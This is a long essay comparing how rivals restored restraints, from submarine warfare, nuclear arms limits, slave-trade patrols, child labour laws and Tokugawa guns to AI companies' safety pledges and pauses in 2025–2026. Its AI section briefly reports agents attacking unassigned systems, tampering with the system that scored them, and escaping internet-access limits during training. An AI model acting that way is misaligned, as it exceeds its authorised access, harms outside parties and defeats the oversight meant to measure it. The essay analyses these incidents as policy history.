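Britain was meanwhile blockading Germany, mainly with surface ships and mines. Each side was attacking the other's trade, but only Germany depended on submarines to do it. Countries still differed in how much they depended on submarines after the war, so Britain wanted to abolish them altogether, while France, which had a weaker fleet, wanted to keep them.

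As a compromise, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed submarines but required them to follow the rules for surface ships. When most of the treaty expired in 1936, governments preserved this rule in a separate protocol with no end date, which Germany also accepted. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, testified that he had trained his crews under regulations that included the treaty's safeguards.

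The rule didn't last long in wartime. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning. Germany gradually removed its remaining restrictions over the following year. British merchant ships carried guns and radioed the positions of submarines they saw, so Germany considered them part of the war effort. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink any ship on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

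After the war, the Allies tried Dönitz at Nuremberg, partly for breaking the 1936 protocol. The judges did not find him guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had broken the protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in zones Germany had declared and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* dates his first order against rescue to early 1940.

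But the judges did not count these breaches towards his sentence. They cited Britain's order about the Skagerrak and a statement by Admiral Chester Nimitz that American submarines had fought the same way in the Pacific from the first day. Dönitz served ten years for his other crimes. *Fathoming Under the Sea* argues that this left the limits of submarine warfare unclear, because the court upheld the rule but punished no one for breaking it.

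The naval lawyer Horace Robertson describes an "apparent gap" between the treaty rule and what navies do. The US Navy's manuals have narrowed the gap by listing exceptions. An enemy merchant ship may lose its protection if, for example, it carries arms, sails in a convoy with warships or passes intelligence to its own side. The San Remo Manual of 1994 is a restatement of the law of war at sea by lawyers and naval experts. It also lets navies attack merchant ships that contribute to military action. The manual isn't binding, though the ICRC calls it the main reference on the subject.

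So the rule survives mostly in law, and in a weaker form than the one governments signed. No navy has waged a submarine campaign against merchant shipping on a comparable scale since 1945, but major naval powers have not fought a long war with each other in that time either. Other attacks on merchant ships are not encouraging. Iran and Iraq hit hundreds of them in the 1980s, mainly with aircraft, missiles and mines, and Yemen's Houthi movement sank several in 2024 and 2025.

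### Nuclear tests and arsenals

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, though no treaty required them to stop. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the two countries carried out more than 170 tests, and neither gained an advantage that would let it win a nuclear war. The fallout reached food and milk far from the test sites, and in October the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war.

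The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect those tests from a distance, but underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so the treaty left out underground tests. None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers carried out well over a thousand more tests underground as they continued competing to build better bombs.

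Limits on arsenals are a looser example of restoration, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had previously held back from building weapons. The first agreement, SALT I in 1972, capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile. The world's stockpile kept growing to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000.

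Larger cuts became possible after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union and tried to reduce the burden of the arms race. In 1985 he and Ronald Reagan jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to create the diplomatic conditions for later treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them while each other's inspectors watched. START I, signed in 1991, cut their long-range forces too.

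The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days after it withdrew. In 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro, Ukraine.

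That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Independent estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side don't by themselves show a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data, though both sides said they were still keeping to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that this left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century.

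Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump ignored the offer. The two sides disagree about which countries a new treaty should include. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno, who said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate". He wants China included, but China refuses to join while its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants Britain and France included.

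Each new participant makes agreement harder. If each government independently had an even chance of accepting the terms, two would both accept 25 per cent of the time, and all five only about 3 per cent. But a treaty between two countries can also fail because of a third that it doesn't cover, as the American complaints about China show.

The two governments agreed in February that they needed to start talks quickly. They still hadn't started by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the words of 1985. Mint reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no cuts or timetable.

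Either country could stay below 1,550 warheads without a treaty, much as the United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed the unratified SALT II agreement for several years. But without inspections, each has to guess how many warheads the other has loaded on its missiles, and may add some of its own as a precaution.

New START also shows a danger of expiry dates. A sunset clause helps to end emergency powers because their supporters have to win a renewal, but in an arms treaty the supporters of restraint have to win it. The submarine protocol had no end date, so the judges at Nuremberg could still apply it, though by then every major navy had ignored it.

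### What made restraint easier to restore and keep

The three cases differ in several ways that could explain their outcomes:

| | Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1939–45 | US–Russian nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule | Uncertain | Very large | Small for each extra warhead, if both can retaliate |
| Could rivals see a breach? | Yes | Usually | Launchers, yes; warheads need inspectors |
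| Could rivals answer in kind? | Yes | Germany's rivals, only weakly | Yes |
| Legal text | In place since 1925 | In place since 1930 | Replaced several times, expired in 2026 |
| Shock before agreement | First World War | First World War | Cuban crisis, for the test ban |
| Result | Held | Broke within months | Held for decades, then lapsed |

Comparing gas and submarines gives the best evidence that a weapon's usefulness matters. Both rules had a legal text and followed the First World War, and governments could usually see when a rival broke them. But a submarine that obeyed its rule lost most of its value as a weapon, while an army could fight well without gas.

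Germany also had less to fear from retaliation at sea. British warships had driven most German merchant ships off the oceans at the start of the war, so Britain had few left to threaten. In the invented game between the two firms, retaliation reduced a cheat's payoff from 3 to 0. If retaliation had left the cheat with more than the 2 it would have received by keeping the agreement, the agreement would have failed however patient the firms were.

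In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) compares restraint over submarines, gas and the bombing of cities, and argues that the cultures of the armed forces explain it better than the strength of the international rules. An army or navy prepares for the kind of war it believes in, and its preparations influence what its government can do. A weapon's usefulness may still affect restraint, but it is harder to measure because officers judge a weapon by how well it suits the war they expect.

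The ability to detect violations mattered most in the nuclear negotiations, where it helped decide which restraints governments could agree on. It couldn't keep governments from breaking the submarine rule, since they did so even though everyone knew that ships were being sunk. Shock seems to help governments reach an agreement more than it helps them keep one. The sinking of the Lusitania caused outrage in 1915, but in 1941 the US Navy was ready to fight the same kind of submarine war within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

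Three cases are too few to tell these causes apart. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover at most three of them. The cases also aren't independent, because many of the same governments took part in all three, and the rules on gas and submarines were both in the same failed treaty. All three are famous cases with formal agreements, so they leave out rivals who wanted to restore a restraint but never signed anything.

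In 1899 governments also agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. In 1907 some of them renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never took place, so the ban is formally still in force for the few countries that accepted it, including Britain and the United States. Both bombed cities on a huge scale in the Second World War. Governments can reaffirm a surviving text, as they did with gas, but this one restrained nobody because aircraft had become too useful.

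## Restoration by a dominant power, a common government or withdrawal

Rivals who signed treaties on gas or missiles had to monitor one another and threaten to retaliate in kind against a breach. A stronger power can also restore a value by punishing those who abandon it. In the hypothetical game between the two firms, a fine of more than 1 would outweigh the gain from skipping the safety test, so both would do better to test even if neither trusted the other. If inspectors caught only one offender in five, the fine would have to be more than 5.

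Someone must be able to penalize those who break the rules. Britain's navy enforced the ban on the slave trade in the nineteenth century, and the federal government eventually enforced labor rules in American cotton mills. A country can instead shut its rivals out, which is how a well-known book explains Japan's move away from guns.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the Africans whom slavers took across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and abolitionists expected other countries to follow, but American, French, Spanish and other traders took over Britain's business. From 1811 to 1850, slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. Like a firm that tests when its competitors do not, Britain also lost market share, and its part of world sugar production fell from 55 per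 cent to 15 as plantations elsewhere went on buying slaves.

The campaign that followed was not a restoration in the sense used here, because European traders had been shipping Africans across the Atlantic for about three centuries and there was no earlier practice of restraint to regain. Abolitionists won recognition for a moral claim that traders had violated on an enormous scale. France comes closer to a restoration. It abolished slavery during its revolution, Napoleon brought slavery back in 1802, and a new republic abolished it again in 1848. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) credits the second abolition to the revolutionary idealism of 1848 rather than to British pressure.

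Britain's main obstacle to ending the slave trade was the law of the sea, which protected merchant ships from foreign navies in peacetime. A slaver could escape a British patrol by flying another country's flag. Britain therefore wanted treaties that let each navy search the other's ships, set up courts with judges from both countries, and allowed the seizure of ships equipped to carry slaves even if none were aboard. Most governments agreed in principle to end the trade but refused these terms. Britain paid Spain £400,000 for a treaty in 1817 but did not get an effective one until 1835.

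Britain then turned to force. In 1839 Parliament told the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the slave trade that year, and the number of slaves arriving there fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851.

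These methods worked on weak countries, but stronger ones resisted. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, then backed down when the United States objected. France made Britain suspend their search agreement in 1845. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, while it was fighting its own slave states. Cuba banned further imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the slave trade's elimination to direct British efforts.

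They estimate that the campaign cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly from disease, and an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Altogether that is slightly more than one full year's income. Their estimate has these parts:

| Loss to Britain, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trading, and supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
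| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

The parts add up to 1.95 per cent, which is more than the stated total. They match it only if the exports to West Africa are left out, and Kaufmann and Pape may have already counted those exports among the supplies for slave traders.

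Either way, enforcement accounts for less than 3 per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest came from giving up profitable business and freeing the slaves, and the estimate of those losses depends on a guess about how much Britain would have earned if it had carried on as before. When Parliament decided whether to keep the patrols, only a small part of the total cost was at stake, so Britain's persistence is less astonishing than it seems from the total. Shoppers did notice the price of sugar, and in 1846 Parliament ended the duties that favoured sugar from British colonies over slave-grown sugar. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba then rose.

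### Why Britain kept paying

French and American critics suspected that Britain wanted an excuse to control the seas. Some also suspected that Britain, having given up slaves itself, wanted its competitors to do the same. West Indian planters did support the patrols for that reason. Kaufmann and Pape reply that the planters had lost their political influence by the late 1830s, when the pressure on other countries became serious, and that most people in Britain would have gained from cheaper sugar.

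The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already declining and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape consider his argument discredited because sugar production reached a record in 1805.

Their own explanation starts with Protestant Dissenters such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many believed God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and the established Church, which discriminated against Dissenters at home. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, while the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points between 1835 and 1857. A government that ignored them could lose office, as one did in 1841 when 33 of its members of Parliament deserted it over a plan to admit slave-grown sugar on equal terms.

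Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor behind support for keeping the patrols. This fits Kaufmann and Pape's account of committed abolitionists, although a member of Parliament who voted on principle might also have had Dissenting voters to please.

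If Kaufmann and Pape are right, a dominant power's willingness to make sacrifices is unreliable. In their account, the campaign depended on a movement with religious conviction and a run of close elections, and they found no other clear case of a country sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad. Even a well-motivated campaign can use unwise methods. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologising this one and urges liberal states to use force sparingly.

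### Child labour in American cotton mills

American states competed for factories, but none could impose its laws on another by force. Twenty-four states had a minimum age for factory work by 1900. It was usually about 14 in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most southern states had none. A Massachusetts mill owner therefore had to compete with southern owners who could hire ten-year-olds.

Alabama limited the hours that children could work in 1887, but it repealed the law in the mid-1890s to attract a cotton company from Massachusetts. In 1903 it restored some protection with a new law that set a minimum age of 12, with several exceptions. Other southern states resisted such laws for longer. Schuman (2017), in *History of child labor in the United States*, describes how many reformers came to favour a federal law because they had failed to get uniform laws state by state.

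Congress passed that law, the Keating–Owen Act, in 1916. It barred from interstate trade the products of factories that employed children under 14 and mines that employed children under 16. Roland Dagenhart, whose sons worked with him in a North Carolina mill, challenged it in court. The government's lawyers argued that goods made by children put stricter states at an unfair disadvantage. In Hammer v. Dagenhart (1918), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had no power to even out such competition. Congress then taxed companies that employed children, but the court struck down the tax in 1922. Two years later Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it.

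A common rule turned out to suit many mill owners. In 1933 their trade association accepted a ban on workers under 16 in an industry code under Franklin Roosevelt's recovery programme. The association mainly wanted to reduce overproduction, and a ban that covered every mill gave no mill an advantage over the others. The Supreme Court struck down the codes in 1935.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a lasting national minimum age for employment, generally 16 for factory work. It also set a minimum wage, which made most children too expensive to hire. In United States v. Darby (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the act unanimously and overruled Hammer v. Dagenhart. It accepted that Congress could stop interstate trade from spreading poor working conditions through competition.

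By then most of the children had already left work. According to the economic historian Robert Whaples, 32.5 per cent of boys aged 10 to 15 had jobs in 1880, 26.1 per cent in 1900 and 6.4 per cent in 1930. The share of girls fell from 12.2 to 2.9 per cent over the same period. Both shares had therefore fallen by about four fifths before the 1938 act. Whaples writes that most economic historians give more credit to rising incomes than to legislation, because higher incomes let parents manage without their children's wages. Schooling also expanded, and machines took over some jobs that children had done.

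State laws might still explain part of the early decline. The economist Carolyn Moehling tested this in 1999 with census data from 1880, 1900 and 1910. A minimum age of 14 would keep 13-year-olds out of factories but not 14-year-olds, so she compared the two groups. If the laws worked, the gap in employment between them should have widened more in states that passed such a law than in states that didn't. She found little effect.

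Feigenbaum and Russo, in *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, later used complete census records from 1880 to 1930 and found large effects, which were strongest in big cities and among children whose parents worked in textiles or manufacturing. The laws had little effect in farm districts or on African American children.

These results conflict less than they seem to. About two thirds of working boys were on farms in 1900, so a factory law could keep most young children out of the mills while barely changing the national figure. Feigenbaum and Russo's larger data set also makes effects on small groups easier to detect. Their evidence is probably the better guide to the effect in the mills.

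Law and economic change may also have worked together. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) presents a model in which adult workers want to ban child labour because children compete with them for jobs, unless their own children earn a large part of the family's income. When new technology rewards skill, parents choose to have fewer children, and more parents favour a ban. Rising incomes and skills can thus create the majority that passes the law. The model has more than one stable outcome, so one country could settle on a ban while a similar country does not.

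### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese warlords adopted guns quickly after Portuguese traders brought new models in 1543, and by the end of the century their armies used thousands. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and the last of them in 1615. His family ruled as shoguns until 1868 and cut most of Japan's ties with Europe in the 1630s.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, popularized the claim that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. He thought this proved that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that a closed, feudal country in a long peace could prove so much.

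Japanese historians have since rejected the central claim. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings. The "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over all their weapons, but in practice officials mostly cared about who could wear swords, which marked a man's class. Villagers kept their guns for hunting and for protecting crops. In one domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the samurai had 200. In another, the 955 households of a mountain district owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Even after a major revolt in 1637 and 1638, a new lord returned confiscated guns to the villagers.

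People largely stopped shooting one another. A 1610 order threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, so protesters fired guns only as signals. Villages controlled their own guns closely, and one refused to renew a man's permit because it thought him selfish.

Gun-making declined too. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made almost 3,900 guns in 1653, but by about 1700 they made only a small fraction of that number each year. The Japanese had known of flintlocks, a more advanced European type, since 1643, but never adopted them widely.

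So Japan kept its guns but stopped fighting with them and improving them. Isolation helped by keeping foreign armies out, but the lords inside Japan stopped competing because one family, the Tokugawa, had defeated them all and continued to supervise them. In that respect the Tokugawa were a common government, like the one in Washington but much harsher.

*No True Scotland*, by the blogger criticalmaas, argues that historians of technology shouldn't dismiss evidence just because it comes from a premodern society. That is fair, and the Tokugawa case is still good evidence that a society can leave a useful weapon undeveloped for two centuries. But it is weak evidence about how countries with armed rivals nearby would behave, because the Tokugawa had hardly any.

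Foreign rivals kept improving their weapons. If their guns and ships had improved by only 1 per cent a year, they would have been more than eight times as good after 215 years. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet the next year and got a treaty. The shogun's government and the regional lords hurried to buy modern rifles, and in 1868 an alliance of lords used its rifles to help overthrow the shogunate.

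### What happened when the protection ended

Force, law and isolation each removed the penalty for restraint in these cases. Only Japan fits well with the idea that the gains could last only as long as the protection did. Even there, restraint had begun to weaken before Perry arrived, because from the 1840s villagers who feared armed gangs increasingly treated their guns as weapons.

The slave trade would probably have continued for years if Britain had stopped its patrols too soon. In 1850, when the House of Commons rejected a motion to withdraw the squadron from West Africa, planters in Brazil and Cuba were still buying enslaved people. Slavers had recently been taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, even with about 30 British ships on patrol. The Atlantic trade didn't revive after the squadron stopped operating in 1869. The United States had abolished slavery in 1865,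 and Cuba and Brazil did so in the 1880s, so smugglers ran out of buyers. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) also describes a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s. Britain had to maintain the patrols only until these changes made them unnecessary, but nobody in 1807 could have known that this would take 60 years.

American courts removed federal protection against child labour in 1918, 1922 and 1935. After the 1935 ruling, the federal Children's Bureau reported that more children were leaving school for work. Child labour did not return to its 1880 level, because many states had their own laws and most families no longer depended on their children's wages. Federal protection therefore had some effect, but much of the decline in child labour persisted without it.

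Nobody can observe what would happen if Congress repealed the 1938 act now. State Innovation Exchange's *How States Can Stop the Corporate Campaign to Roll Back Child Labor Protections* (2024), an advocacy report, describes efforts to loosen state rules while federal standards remain in place. Without those standards, states might well compete by letting teenagers work longer hours or do more dangerous jobs. A return of ten-year-olds to cotton mills seems much less likely, since few parents would send them. The act applies only within the United States, so it never protected American mills from foreign competitors that employed children.

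Japan's modern gun laws are another, clearer exception to the rule. Enomoto traces them to the Allied occupation after the Second World War rather than to the Tokugawa. The occupiers ordered the government to disarm civilians, and by the end of March 1946 it had collected about 396,000 rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords, among many other weapons. Japanese officials resisted the order at first, but Japan kept the ban after it regained independence in 1952, replaced it with its own law in 1958, and still prohibits most private guns. Having unarmed civilians in 1952 did not put Japan at a disadvantage against any foreign rival, whereas lords who went without modern rifles in the 1850s risked defeat by someone who had them.

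## Safety commitments that AI developers dropped and took up again

AI developers wrote most of their own safety promises, and no federal inspector stops them from changing those promises. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each weakened a safety promise. In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke into outside computers during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and in November Anthropic said it had postponed work on its next model. This record covers less than two years, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

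### Three weakened promises

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. They meant competition between countries, but the change also freed Google to seek military work that other AI companies had begun to accept.

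OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out safeguards for models that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor, but adding it did not itself weaken them.

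Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone further than either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely, and it gave up the pledge in anticipation.

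Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous as reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Some safeguards were also more than any one company could put in place. The research institute RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". A developer that promised to wait for such security might have had to stop without knowing when it could restart.

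The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead and hasn't yet made a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic can't match them. Neither applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation in which the invented firms found it hardest to bring back their test.

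Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The old pledge had little visible effect on training. Anthropic reports that it introduced the stricter safeguards required in 2025 at reasonable cost, and it has not described any case in which the pledge forced it to stop training.

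### Pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents attacked systems they had no instructions to target and tried to interfere with the system that was scoring them. Anthropic's models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic disclosed another case in September.

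Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

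The companies did pause work, if their accounts are accurate, but the pauses were closer to responses to a malfunction than to a restored commitment. Each company stopped work that had gone wrong or might go wrong again, and set its own terms for restarting.

Calls for a more general slowdown came from inside the industry. Employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies and democratic governments coordinate on the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

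Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access for evaluators at OpenAI, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Only withholding them would leave out most of what Amodei had asked for, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

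On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and sets no common limit on the pace of AI development. It is an agreement in the sense used earlier, and its terms leave each company free to race.

### What the evaluators can see

On the day of Amodei's essay, Fortune ran the headline *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The first team with employee-like access started about a month later. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun to give this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

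The terms are more generous than those of an ordinary audit. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what Anthropic took out. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

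The limits on outside evaluators resemble those that states place on weapons inspectors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, but it still chooses its evaluators, and those with the lowest of its three levels of access need its permission to publish.

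The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither company has fully kept the promise of employee-like access in practice. OpenAI had still not granted the access it promised in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Evaluators can be useful even without full access. Anthropic's February policy requires regular public reports on the risks of its models, and in the first report the company argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The review shows that an outside reviewer was willing to publish an unwelcome judgement, though not that the risk was high. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust,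 a body that oversees its public mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, though none of these measures lets a reviewer halt a training run (Anthropic 2026).

Embedded evaluators are also a new safeguard rather than a restored one. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop under certain conditions, and seven months later it offered to let outside evaluators observe its work. Their presence could make a later promise to stop more credible to rivals.

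### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic came closer to its old pledge in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

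According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also held back some new models from general release, and it credits the delay with helping it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

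A six-week delay could matter in this race because, as Amodei wrote, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

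The best evidence that the delay happened is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, which listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to its business. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. METR's team may be able to check the rest from inside the company.

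Anthropic also announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and to give people time to study each model before that research begins. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

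In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures assume that each wait delays the next model by its full length. The real delay could be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during the wait.

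Google did not visibly slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The count doesn't show how carefully Google tested the models or whether it delayed anything in private.

By early December, the companies' words and actions matched only in places:

| Safeguard | Written commitment | Reported practice |
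|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards are inadequate | General pledge dropped in February | At least six weeks' delay to the next model |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Promised in September | METR began work in October, with limits |
| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators | Promised in September | Still a promise in mid-October |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve its successors | 14 days, as an experiment | Too recent to judge |
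| Google stays out of weapons work | Pledge removed in February 2025 | No part in the 2026 slowdown |

In the first row, Anthropic has partly resumed the practice of pausing but has not restored the rule that required it, which is the reverse of publishing a testing policy and ignoring it. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, still contained the appendix that makes its commitments depend on competitors. A future chief executive could skip the next pause without breaking any promise.

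### Testing the explanations

Equal capability can't explain the change by itself, because the leading developers were already close when they weakened their promises. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and Amodei again described a close race in November 2026. Since the race was close throughout, its closeness doesn't explain why Anthropic loosened its policy in February and slowed down later that year. Anthropic's policy also requires less restraint when careless rivals are close. Abiri infers from the narrowing gap that if a lead disappears within months, a country that gives up safety rules to gain one may go without the rules for much longer than it keeps the lead.

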